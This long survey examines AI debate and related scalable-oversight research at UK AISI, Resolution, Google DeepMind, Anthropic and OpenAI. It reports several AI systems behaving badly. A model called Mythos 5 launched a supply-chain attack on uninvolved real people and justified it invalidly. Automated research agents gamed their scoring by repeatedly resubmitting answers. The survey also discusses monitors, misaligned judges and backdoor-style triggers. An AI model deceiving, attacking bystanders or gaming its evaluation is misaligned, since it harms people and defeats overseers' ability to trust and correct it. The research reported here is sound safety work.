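Learning theorists want to explain why a model that scores well in training may act unsafely elsewhere. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists possible causes, including unfamiliar inputs, a badly specified reward and failures of human oversight. An explanation would help show whether debaters can learn the honest strategies that exist according to the theorems.

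UK AISI acknowledged that many of its alignment questions were about scalable oversight and debate. It said this mostly reflected what its own teams and collaborators had worked on and did not indicate which areas mattered most.

The institute also recruited in person, at an invite-only meeting in London on 29–31 October. Irving (2025) announced the meeting to users of the proof language Lean in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*. A core theme was getting more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including people new to safety research.

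### The Alignment Project

UK AISI set up the Alignment Project to fund this research. The UK government announced the fund, worth more than £15 million, on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The partners were the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research funders CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA, the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

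Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private funders offered to invest in start-ups. The advisory board included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. Goldwasser helped found the theory of interactive proofs, on which debate theory draws heavily.

The first awards followed in early 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Another £12 million had brought the total funding to £27 million, and the new partners were OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money, £5.6 million ($7.5 million in OpenAI's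 *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged about £450,000.

UK AISI described three of the projects in its announcement, and none of them studies debate. The closest is Scientist AI, from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This is a form of scalable oversight, but the checker does not compete to persuade a judge, as a debater would. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims.

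A team that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT is applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One part of the project, "memory design", studies what designers can achieve by making an AI remember or forget. The team presents this as a general question about AI systems, but debate protocols already rely on forgetting, for example in cross-examination.

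The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. Current methods can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. More predictable training might eventually help researchers tell whether debaters end up honest, though the project concerns AI training in general.

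These examples fit UK AISI's aim of drawing on many disciplines. The announcement doesn't break down the £27 million or the 60 awards by topic, so it doesn't show how much of the money went to debate.

UK AISI expected to open a second round in summer 2026. It later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

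### From Sequent to Resolution

In June 2026, Irving and six co-founders launched a nonprofit called Sequent. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from UK AISI's alignment team. The other four, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from the research group Timaeus. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics based on geometry, to study how neural networks learn. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) described Sequent as having a portfolio of under-resourced research bets.

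Resolution is the same organisation under a new name. Two weeks after the launch, Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend and former colleague had started a formal verification company called Sequent only about a month before theirs. The new name refers to a method of generating proofs in logic and to a technique in geometry for making irregular shapes easier to analyse. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Irving was introduced as chief scientist at Resolution when debating Eliezer Yudkowsky at a conference in August.

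The founders first hoped to raise $100–150 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reported that this single funder had promised $160 million six weeks after the first conversation. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's donation, the base grant alone is about three times the size of the Alignment Project.

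Resolution is based mainly in Berkeley and wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It plans to hire experienced researchers, and the founders acknowledge that this could make it harder for other organisations to find senior people. They also worry that they may leave fewer openings for people early in their careers, and they don't currently plan to recruit those who need much mentoring. A small part of the grant will go to outside research and shared infrastructure.

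### How much of Resolution's agenda is debate

The founders want people to have good reasons to expect a superintelligent system to be safe before anyone trains it. Resolution argues that AI companies mostly develop methods that work but don't show when those methods will fail. A better scientific understanding of how networks learn could remedy this, as could the kind of asymptotic guarantee that UK AISI sought from debate. Resolution hopes to prove such guarantees under certain assumptions about training, though it doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks. It then hopes to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

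The founders don't know of any single approach that is very likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue several at once. Their launch post lists five areas.

- Scalable oversight, which covers amplification, debate and Scientist AI.
- Learning theory, including the work from Timaeus.
- Heuristic arguments, the approach developed at ARC.
- Game theory, including the design of incentives.
- Personas, or simple structure in the way models behave.

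Debate is therefore one of three methods named in one of five areas. The list is a poor guide to spending because the founders planned to start with only some of the areas and make the final choice based on which research directors joined. Those directors will have a lot of freedom but will report to Irving, who has worked on debate longer than almost anyone.

Debate also appears in the plans for combining the areas. The founders write that a method like debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria. They want learning theory and game theory to identify the equilibria that training does reach, which is the part of UK AISI's safety case with the least support. Timaeus's work in learning theory might show when in training to intervene, but not what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight could help with that.

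Including heuristic arguments brings together two lines of research that separated when Christiano left debate. Resolution points out that work on heuristic arguments has produced conjectures in complexity theory, which people from other parts of that field might be able to settle. The founders see ARC as a separate organisation and hope such groups will share ideas more often.

The portfolio has since broadened. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announces projects on how to understand concepts, on trust and legitimacy, and on the foundations of game theory. One team member thinks this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers efforts to delay it a higher priority.

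Much of the money is for computing, because Resolution wants AI to do a large share of the research. The founders think theory will make AI-generated results easier to check, since a proof and an experiment can expose different mistakes. They don't claim to have solved the problem of supervising such research, and they cite the concerns Bowkis and colleagues raised at UK AISI.

The founders also plan to report any negative results. They chose not to join an AI company partly so that, if they find only obstacles, they are free to say so loudly. For debate, negative results could include more work like Li and colleagues' lower bound.

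### What UK AISI works on now

Irving and Pfau had both worked on the debate safety case, and other members of the institute's alignment team joined them at Resolution. The institute's most prominent work on overseeing AI is now about monitoring. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, calls monitorability a priority research area. Monitorability is how well monitors can catch a particular AI system misbehaving. A monitor is often another frontier model that reads an agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes while planning them.

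The institute had warned in May that this kind of oversight could become harder, in a report that drew on 25 expert interviews. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) then used pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that make models monitorable. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Marie Buhl, the first author of the debate safety case, is a co-author.

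Monitoring is meant to catch an agent's bad actions before they cause harm, whatever the agent's aims, while debate is meant to train the agent to be honest. The safety case needs both because it assumes that other safeguards will keep any single bad decision from doing much damage. The December findings concern the kind of safeguard that UK AISI had said would not reliably scale, so they strengthen the case for also working on debate or another alignment method.

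UK AISI still does research that it labels alignment. In July 2026, during one of its tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (compromising software or services that targets rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

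Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. Their investigation is also relevant to debate because it shows a model acting in a way that contradicts an answer it gives when questioned. An opponent could point out such a contradiction to a judge, but the researchers did not test whether debate would expose it.

UK AISI also plans to work with developers on technical practices and controls, particularly for risks that now arise during model development. It set out this plan in October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It hopes the practices will later inform formal standards, but it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

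Debate was central to UK AISI's alignment work in 2025, when the institute built a safety case on it and wrote many of its research questions around it. The record from late 2026 does not show that it still is. The institute's stated priority is monitorability, its recent alignment paper is an incident investigation, and several of the people who led the debate work have left. The institute may still fund debate research through grants, and its published agenda still includes the questions about prover-estimator debate. But the people most committed to answering them are now at Resolution, where debate competes with several other approaches for staff and money.

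## Debate as one layer: Google DeepMind's plan

Obfuscated arguments, fragile claims and biased judges can all lead a debate to the wrong verdict. This would be disastrous if debate were the only protection against a dishonest system. If a developer has other safeguards, debate only has to improve training, and the other safeguards have to catch enough of what debate misses. Google DeepMind has built its safety plan on this approach.

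### How much an imperfect debate can help

Suppose a model can either answer a hard question carefully or bluff. A judge working alone accepts only 90% of careful answers, because some are hard to follow, but 95% of bluffs, because the model has learned to make them look good. Training on these verdicts teaches the model to bluff. If an opponent exposes one bluff in five and doesn't affect the careful answers, the judge accepts 95% × 80% = 76% of bluffs, so training favours careful answers even though the opponent misses most bluffs.

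This works only for bluffs that an opponent sometimes exposes. If opponents never expose one kind of bluff, training still rewards it more than honesty, and the model may specialise in it. The developer therefore needs a second safeguard, such as a monitor that checks the deployed model's actions.

Imagine 10,000 harmful actions that a model might take. Training with debate prevents 90% of them, and a monitor would catch 90% of them. The chance that a harmful action gets past both is

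P(both fail) = P(debate fails) × P(monitor fails, given that debate failed).

If the failures are independent, the last term is 10% and 100 actions get through. If the monitor misses exactly the actions that debate failed to prevent, the last term is 100% and all 1,000 get through.

Real safeguards probably fall in between. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions exploit a human bias that neither safeguard can detect. Each safeguard still misses 1,000 actions in total, so it misses 500 of the other 9,500, or about 5.3%. If the failures among those 9,500 are independent, about 26 of those actions get past both safeguards, bringing the total to about 526. The table adds a third safeguard that also misses 10%.

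| How the safeguards fail | Past debate alone | Past two safeguards | Past three safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| With 500 failures in common | 1,000 | 526 | 501 |
| Always together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A developer who tested each safeguard separately would measure the same 10% failure rate in every row. In the middle row, a third safeguard stops only 25 more actions, so the developer would do better to work on the shared blind spot.

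*AI safety via debate* and its successors say little about how debate's failures overlap with those of other methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this overlap for a range of alignment techniques, including debate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests combining several control strategies and trying to quantify the probability that they jointly succeed.

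### Two lines of defence

The fullest published plan of this kind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025. Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team. The plan considers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Debate belongs to the part about misalignment, where an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. In an example from Google DeepMind (2025), an AI asked to book cinema tickets hacks into the ticketing system to take seats that other people already have.

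The first line of defence is to train the model to pursue the right goals. The second is AI control, which here mainly means monitoring the model and restricting its access. Shah and colleagues want both because, whatever the first line could do in principle, they expect that "in practice there will remain some holes".

Shah and colleagues also thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favoured methods that developers could quickly add to existing training. Other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. They assumed that AI will improve without very large jumps relative to the computing power and research put into it. Developers could then test their safeguards on each generation of AI and plan only for the next few. This is a lower standard than that of ARC, which rejects a method if anyone can describe a plausible world in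 which it fails.

### Amplified oversight

In the plan, the goal of amplified oversight is to give feedback on an AI's output that is as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect. People often can't see those reasons unaided, so the plan uses AI to reveal them.

A second model can point out mistakes in a model's work that people would miss. McAleese and colleagues found in 2024 that people caught more bugs in code with such a model than without one. If people can't tell whether the criticism is right, another model can criticise it.

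Debate continues this sequence, which helps explain why the plan treats it as the prototype of amplified oversight. Shah and colleagues intended to work mostly on debate because researchers can study some of its problems theoretically before superhuman AI exists, and can also run experiments, since language models can already take part in debates.

Shah and colleagues compare debate mainly with weak-to-strong generalisation, which accepts flawed supervision and tries to change the training set-up so that a strong model still learns the right behaviour. They were more hopeful about improving the supervision than about controlling how a model generalises. They also discuss eliciting latent knowledge, including Burns and colleagues' earlier method for finding truth in a model's activations without labelled answers. Farquhar and colleagues had found in 2023 that probes trained this way picked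 out the most prominent feature in the data, which wasn't necessarily truth. Shah and colleagues concluded that, without dramatic theoretical advances, progress on these alternatives would probably have to come from experiments alone.

### The weaknesses the plan acknowledges

The plan lists obfuscated arguments as a problem that remains after doubly-efficient debate and cross-examination. Two months later, Jonah Brown-Cohen, one of the plan's core contributors, published prover-estimator debate with colleagues.

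This problem still matters when debate is only one layer. Shah and colleagues write that if honest debaters can't efficiently answer bad-faith arguments, debate will fail to achieve amplified oversight. A debate that exposes some bluffs can still improve training, as in the earlier example, but if a model can always obfuscate, debate never penalises it for doing so.

Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI may have good reasons it can't put into words, a problem close to the one that led Christiano to leave debate. They say amplified oversight should take such reasons into account, but they don't propose a way to do it within a debate.

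Human bias is a further weakness. Raters, especially tired ones, may prefer longer answers even when those answers are no better, and training can then teach the model to be long-winded. The plan suggests avoiding situations where bias is extreme, or modelling people's errors and correcting for them. The second option is ambitious because it requires knowing what people would have said without the bias.

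Even perfect verdicts in training wouldn't guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the plan relies on other methods to deal with that.

### How the parts fit together

A full debate about every action would take too many resources, so the plan gives most of the work to AI judges that need fewer. They provide rewards during training and act as monitors during use. Unlike a debate, which must reach a verdict, these judges can refer a case for further review, so they need good estimates of their own uncertainty.

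Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that uses little compute flags 10,000 actions, including 99 of the harmful ones, and sends them to a reviewer that uses more. The reviewer examines only 1% of the actions, but it never sees the harmful one that the monitor confidently cleared, so better debate at the second stage would not catch it. This is why the monitor's overconfidence matters so much, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that language models are unreliable at reporting their uncertainty.

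Uncertainty estimates can also guide training towards unusual situations in which the model may misbehave, but developers can't construct every such situation. For example, a deceptive model could behave well until it receives the prime factors of a particular huge number. Developers can't create that test unless they can factor the number. The plan discusses changing the model's internal activations instead, so that it behaves as if it had received the factors. Developers would have to avoid activations that lead the model to treat the bad behaviour as what they want.

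The judge may be misaligned and ignore what the model does wrong. Developers can use the previous generation of AI as the judge, assuming they have already aligned it. This makes sense for the first line of defence, but the second line is supposed to work even if that assumption is false. Developers can therefore also test the judge with planted failures, made by slightly altering real data so that the judge can't tell them apart from real failures. To protect a particular bad behaviour, a misaligned judge has to ignore it consistently, because training will probably still remove the behaviour if the judge flags it even half the time.

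Shah and colleagues guard against shared failures mainly by recommending that developers check the finished model with different techniques from those used in training. When bad behaviour disappears during training, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge can't see, and the developer can't use the same judge to find out which. Shah and colleagues also say that monitoring should ideally be "decorrelated" from the techniques used in training.

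A debater could use interpretability tools to read its opponent's activations and show the judge that the opponent is lying. But if those tools affect the reward, training will push the model towards activations that fool them, and the developer can no longer trust them in a final check. The plan suggests that it may be prudent to withhold from the judge any tools the developer wants to use for that check.

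Debate raises the same issue. The plan proposes sending the most suspicious or unclear actions to expensive monitors, "such as those defined by amplified oversight". If the developer trains a model with debate and then uses debate to review its suspicious actions, an argument that misled the judge in training may mislead it again. The two safeguards would then be closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. Using different judges might reduce the overlap, but not if they share human biases.

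### What Google DeepMind used in 2026

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say that the 2025 plan is still the best statement of their team's overall vision, and that the team now focuses more on getting its work into production. Its contributions to production include probes, which read a model's activations to detect misuse, and monitors for AI agents that Google uses internally. The team also works with the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, on how those models behave after training.

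The amplified oversight team was putting most of its effort into debate experiments that it had not yet published. In August, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reported a research experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which they used debate to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. None of these publications reports that the company has used debate to train or monitor a production model.

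The second line of defence was more developed than debate, which remained a candidate for improving the first. In June the company published a separate roadmap for controlling AI agents. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (2026), the company acknowledges in the roadmap that nobody may ever fully solve alignment. The roadmap treats agents as potential rogue insiders, and Google was already running some of the monitoring it calls for.

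Much of that monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write down as they work. Shah and Farquhar argue that current models need to write out their reasoning to do the hardest tasks, so monitors can read it when monitoring matters most. They are preparing for models that no longer write it out. That preparation is more urgent because UK AISI found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. If monitors become less reliable, more will depend on training models well, which debate is meant to do.

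The team has also changed its view of experiments on current models. It used to avoid them as poor guides to future risks, but now thinks that current models are probably similar to near-future ones that could greatly speed up AI research. Giving personal views in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, Shah said that success with current systems isn't much evidence about superhuman ones, whose arguments people might struggle to follow. This matters for debate because it is supposed to help people supervise those superhuman systems.

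### The danger of false confidence

Critics of layered safety worry that a safeguard with unknown gaps could be worse than none. If debate appears to work, a company may deploy a more capable system than it otherwise would, or spend less on other checks, even though nobody sees the flaws that both debaters missed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* similarly warns that scalable oversight in general could increase risk if developers use it to build systems beyond what people can reliably monitor. It also points out that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems doing the overseeing.

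A debate can also give people unwarranted confidence even when everything in it is true. Holland and colleagues note that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how a judge interprets it. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a version of this problem in practice when it studied people checking facts with help from an AI. According to Shah and Farquhar, evidence found by the AI helped a great deal, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make people trust it too much and lower their accuracy. Debate depends on showing the judge reasoning. An opponent might counteract the excess trust, but this experiment didn't test that.

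One of Google DeepMind's own safety cases relied on an unproven safeguard. The company argued that a model wasn't capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming. It assumed that AI systems used inside the company would be overseen at least as effectively as human employees are, so a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human to do severe damage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the company asserted this without demonstrating it. In the CrowdStrike outage, for example, a change that had gone through ordinary procedures caused severe harm without any stealth. The criticism concerns ordinary oversight, but a safety case that relied on debate could have the same flaw.

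Google DeepMind plans to test its safeguards by attacking them. A "red team" looks for cases where an assumption fails, and gets unrealistic advantages to compensate for attacks it might not think of. Shah and colleagues cite a warning from 2018, when a team completely defeated six defences and partly defeated a seventh, within months of other researchers presenting them. All seven had appeared to protect image classifiers against deliberately altered pictures, but only because the earlier attacks were weak. Shah and colleagues concede that such tests are better at finding weaknesses than at proving there are none.

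The company also doesn't claim that its plan will work for every future system. In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, a transcript of the same interview, Shah rejects the idea that the goal is to know how to align superintelligence "or else do nothing". The team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. Shah expects many problems, including the difficulty of oversight, to become visible early enough for researchers to work on them. But Shah accepts that a system might behave well until it is powerful enough to take over, so the methods must keep working beyond the point where developers can safely test them.

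This is a good answer for gaps that a red team can find, or that appear first in weaker models. It is less convincing for blind spots that debate and monitoring share, because testing each method separately won't reveal them. Experimenters could measure the overlap using math problems with known answers. They would collect the wrong answers that the debate judge accepted, give them to the monitor, and count how many it also missed.

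## Debate in the plans of Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei, who helped invent AI debate at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic. Both companies named debate in their early plans for supervising advanced AI. In the oversight work they have described more recently, one model criticises, reviews or learns from another, but no opponent argues the other side. Google DeepMind still treats debate as the prototype of amplified oversight.

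### Anthropic's debates with a human judge

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists "versions of AI-AI debate" among the oversight methods the company was researching, along with Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. Anthropic thought scaling up supervision might be the most promising way to train systems that exceed human abilities while keeping them safe. It also cited debate as a reason to do safety research on large models, since smaller ones couldn't debate well enough.

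The detailed agenda came from a group at Anthropic and New York University. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) called human-moderated debate between AI systems the main agenda he and his collaborators were pursuing. They wanted reliable answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer, such as which molecules might treat a new disease. They were willing to leave many questions unanswered if they could trust the answers they did get.

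1. A human judge gets a question with two possible answers, and each of two AI debaters has to defend one of them.
2. The debaters and the judge talk freely. The debaters have to support factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or code to run.
3. The judge states how likely each answer is, and can stay at 50% if neither side has made a complete case.
4. Training rewards each debater for the judge's confidence in its answer. The judge also trains, on questions whose answers the experimenters know.

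The judge in this design evaluates the whole argument, whereas recursive debate breaks it into a tree of subclaims. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* explains that letting debates end undecided was meant to reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the judge wouldn't have to rule when neither side had a clear case.

The reward formula from Anthropic's experiments shows how far this helps. If the judge gives answer A a probability p_A and answer B a probability p_B, the rewards are

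R_A = ln(p_A / p_B), R_B = −R_A.

If the judge assigns A a 75% probability, the debater defending A scores about 1.1 and its opponent scores −1.1. At 50%, both score zero. A debater with the wrong answer therefore can't win by confusing the judge, but it still scores higher that way than by losing. Training could then produce many undecided debates, which are safer than wrong verdicts but leave the question unanswered.

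Bowman accepted part of this limitation, saying that if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, "we're stuck". The 2018 proposal was meant to handle such cases, but he thought it still had open theoretical problems. His agenda therefore avoids the hardest part of the 2020 problem by aiming only for a judge to learn whatever a debater can fully justify, which may be much less than all the knowledge stored in the model.

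Anthropic tested a simpler version, in which two debaters each wrote one essay about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters and the judge were all based on Anthropic's model Claude 2. Over 50 steps of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw only the questions stayed at about 67%. For simplicity, the judge could not abstain, so the experiment did not test the proposed remedy for obfuscated arguments. The researcher who ran it viewed debate mainly as a method for low-stakes settings, where average performance matters and undecided debates matter less.

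Bowman saw debate as a last resort for important questions, or as a way to check whether other methods of getting truthful answers work. He expected a small group of heavily trained judges to be enough for this, and didn't expect ordinary users to judge debates.

An audience member asked what would happen if both debaters were confidently wrong. Bowman replied that the judge would have to check the evidence and the logic, and that a successful case would often be "pretty close to a proof". That would make debates long and expensive. Another questioner worried that training would teach debaters to exploit people's blind spots. Bowman suspected that careful judges could learn to resist most fallacies if someone kept pointing them out, but agreed that debate would fail if some flaws in human reasoning were too deep to overcome this way.

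### How debate became less prominent at Anthropic

By January 2025, debate was one of many suggestions in Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. In it, members of the company's Alignment Science team described problems they wanted researchers to work on, including many that the team didn't have the capacity to pursue. They put debate under "recursive oversight", where a developer starts with an imperfect reward R, uses AI assistance to build a better reward R′, and tries to repeat the process. They said they would be excited to see more work on recursive oversight, but they don't mention obfuscated arguments when discussing it.

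They also suggested a way to test whether debate can correct systematic human error. Researchers would take a task with a reliable reward R*, add deliberate errors to R* to make a flawed reward R, and tell the model what some of the errors are. They would then train the model on R, with and without debate, and score the result using R*. The model would know how to exploit its judge and have an incentive to do so, but the researchers could still see when it did.

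Ten months later, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document he had written for colleagues. It lists nine research directions, including scalable oversight, interpretability, AI control and automating alignment research. Hubinger thought models might now be capable enough to get some of the "many possible ideas" for scalable oversight working, but he didn't name debate or obfuscated arguments. He had counted debate among the "major contenders" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), written while he was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit.

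Hubinger's view of the current situation suggests why debate may have seemed less urgent. He thought people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly. Anthropic's staff sometimes needed a model's help to review records of what another model had done, but only because the records were so long. In the comments on the essay, he added that the company still relied extensively on direct human oversight and review to catch alignment problems. He was more worried about models that behave well for the wrong reasons, and hoped interpretability could detect problems that their behaviour alone would not reveal.

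Anthropic's Alignment Science blog shows a similar change in emphasis. None of the titles or summaries in its list of articles up to July 2026 mentions debate. The 2026 articles include work on auditing models for hidden behaviour, testing monitors for blind spots, and training models to report what they have learned, which is closer to eliciting latent knowledge than to debate.

### Automated alignment researchers

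In April 2026, Anthropic described another possible route to scalable oversight, in which AI agents look for oversight methods themselves. In its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model represents people, and the strong model represents an AI smarter than they are.

The agents tried to increase the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

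PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model's best possible score is 80%. If the strong model scores 64.6% after training on the teacher's answers, the PGR is 0.23. If it scores 79.4%, the PGR is 0.97.

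The study's main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. In five more days, the agents reached 0.97, at a total cost of about $18,000. Each agent worked separately but could read the others' findings and code. They made much faster progress when each started from a different vague suggestion, because otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas.

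In the technical report *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned earlier oversight methods. The closest to debate was critic training, in which the strong model learns to write criticisms that help the weak teacher judge. It scored no higher than 0.23 on the main task. But the strong model had only about four billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues warn that methods based on reinforcement learning may fail on small models and still work on larger ones.

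One of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used an idea from research on eliciting latent knowledge. It searched the strong model's activations for a pattern that might represent truth, then gave more weight to training examples where this pattern matched the weak teacher's labels.

The agents' best method also did well on other data, with PGRs of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. They suspected they had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough.

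The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked and see each score, so an agent could change its answer to one yes-or-no question, submit again, and learn the right answer from whether the score rose. In mathematics, an agent ignored the weak teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

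Measuring performance gap recovered (PGR) requires correct answers to compare against, and people won't have those for the questions debate is meant to settle. This seriously limits its use for oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose an unusually easy problem to automate and that most alignment problems have no such objective score. It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge vaguer work, such as planning a research project. This plan uses weak-to-strong training where it might otherwise use a debate judge. Wen and colleagues mention debate only as a way to make a pool of research ideas somewhat less repetitive.

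A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on ten problems that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. The agents trained small models for about 30 minutes at a time. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements across several benchmarks, so a method that failed completely on one scored zero overall. The best methods improved on the original models for all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

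These methods also beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. The comparison favoured the agents, because each agent team could refine its work over many attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The three researchers chose these problems partly because a benchmark could decide whether a method worked. They describe scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, by contrast, as hard to supervise. The agents' success therefore gives little evidence about whether they could solve the problem that led researchers to debate. People still disagree about how much alignment research to entrust to AI.

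### OpenAI's plan for AI-assisted evaluation

By 2022, OpenAI's main approach to oversight was recursive reward modelling, a method related to debate. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, sets out three aims: to train models with human feedback, to train models that help people evaluate AI, and to train models to do alignment research. For the second aim, OpenAI wanted to use debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling.

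In recursive reward modelling, people train a model to help them evaluate a harder task, then use the better evaluations to train another model. For example, a person who hasn't read a book can check a summary of it faster if a model first summarises each chapter. Unlike a debater, the assisting model has no opponent that gains by exposing its mistakes. OpenAI recognised that this assistance could amplify even subtle biases and weaknesses in the assisting model.

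OpenAI had already trained a model to criticise its own summaries. People who read its criticisms found 50% more flaws on average, and the criticisms also helped with summaries that other people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called this a surprisingly strong result, since the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. It made him considerably more optimistic about recursive reward modelling. The 2022 plan doesn't mention obfuscated arguments, although Barnes and Christiano had reported them at OpenAI 20 months earlier.

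The third aim became the centre of OpenAI's next programme. In July 2023 the company launched Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The goal was to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use many copies of it to align more powerful systems. Its work included using AI to help people evaluate other AI and studying weak-to-strong generalisation by training GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, and Leike joined Anthropic. He was one of the researchers on Anthropic's first study of automated alignment researchers, which has much the same goal.

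### Critics and prover-verifier games

The Superalignment team's scalable oversight group developed CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a programming question and a model's answer, then writes comments about the mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes how the group trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the comments and the model learns to write ones that rate well. People deliberately inserted bugs into many of the training examples, so the raters knew at least one bug that a good critic should find.

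People preferred the model's criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The model also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

In a debate, the programmer's side could answer a false report, although the exchange might lead to an obfuscated argument. A critic without an opponent avoids long arguments, but the person has to decide alone whether to believe the critic.

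In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published work on prover-verifier games, which are closer to debate. They trained a model, using three roles, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could check.

1. A "helpful" prover earned a reward for a correct solution that the verifier found convincing.
2. A "sneaky" prover earned a reward for a wrong solution that the verifier found convincing.
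3. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including new ones from both provers. The researchers then repeated the process.

The two provers never answer each other, and the verifier reads each solution separately. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's. Training only for correct answers, without this game, had made solutions harder to check.

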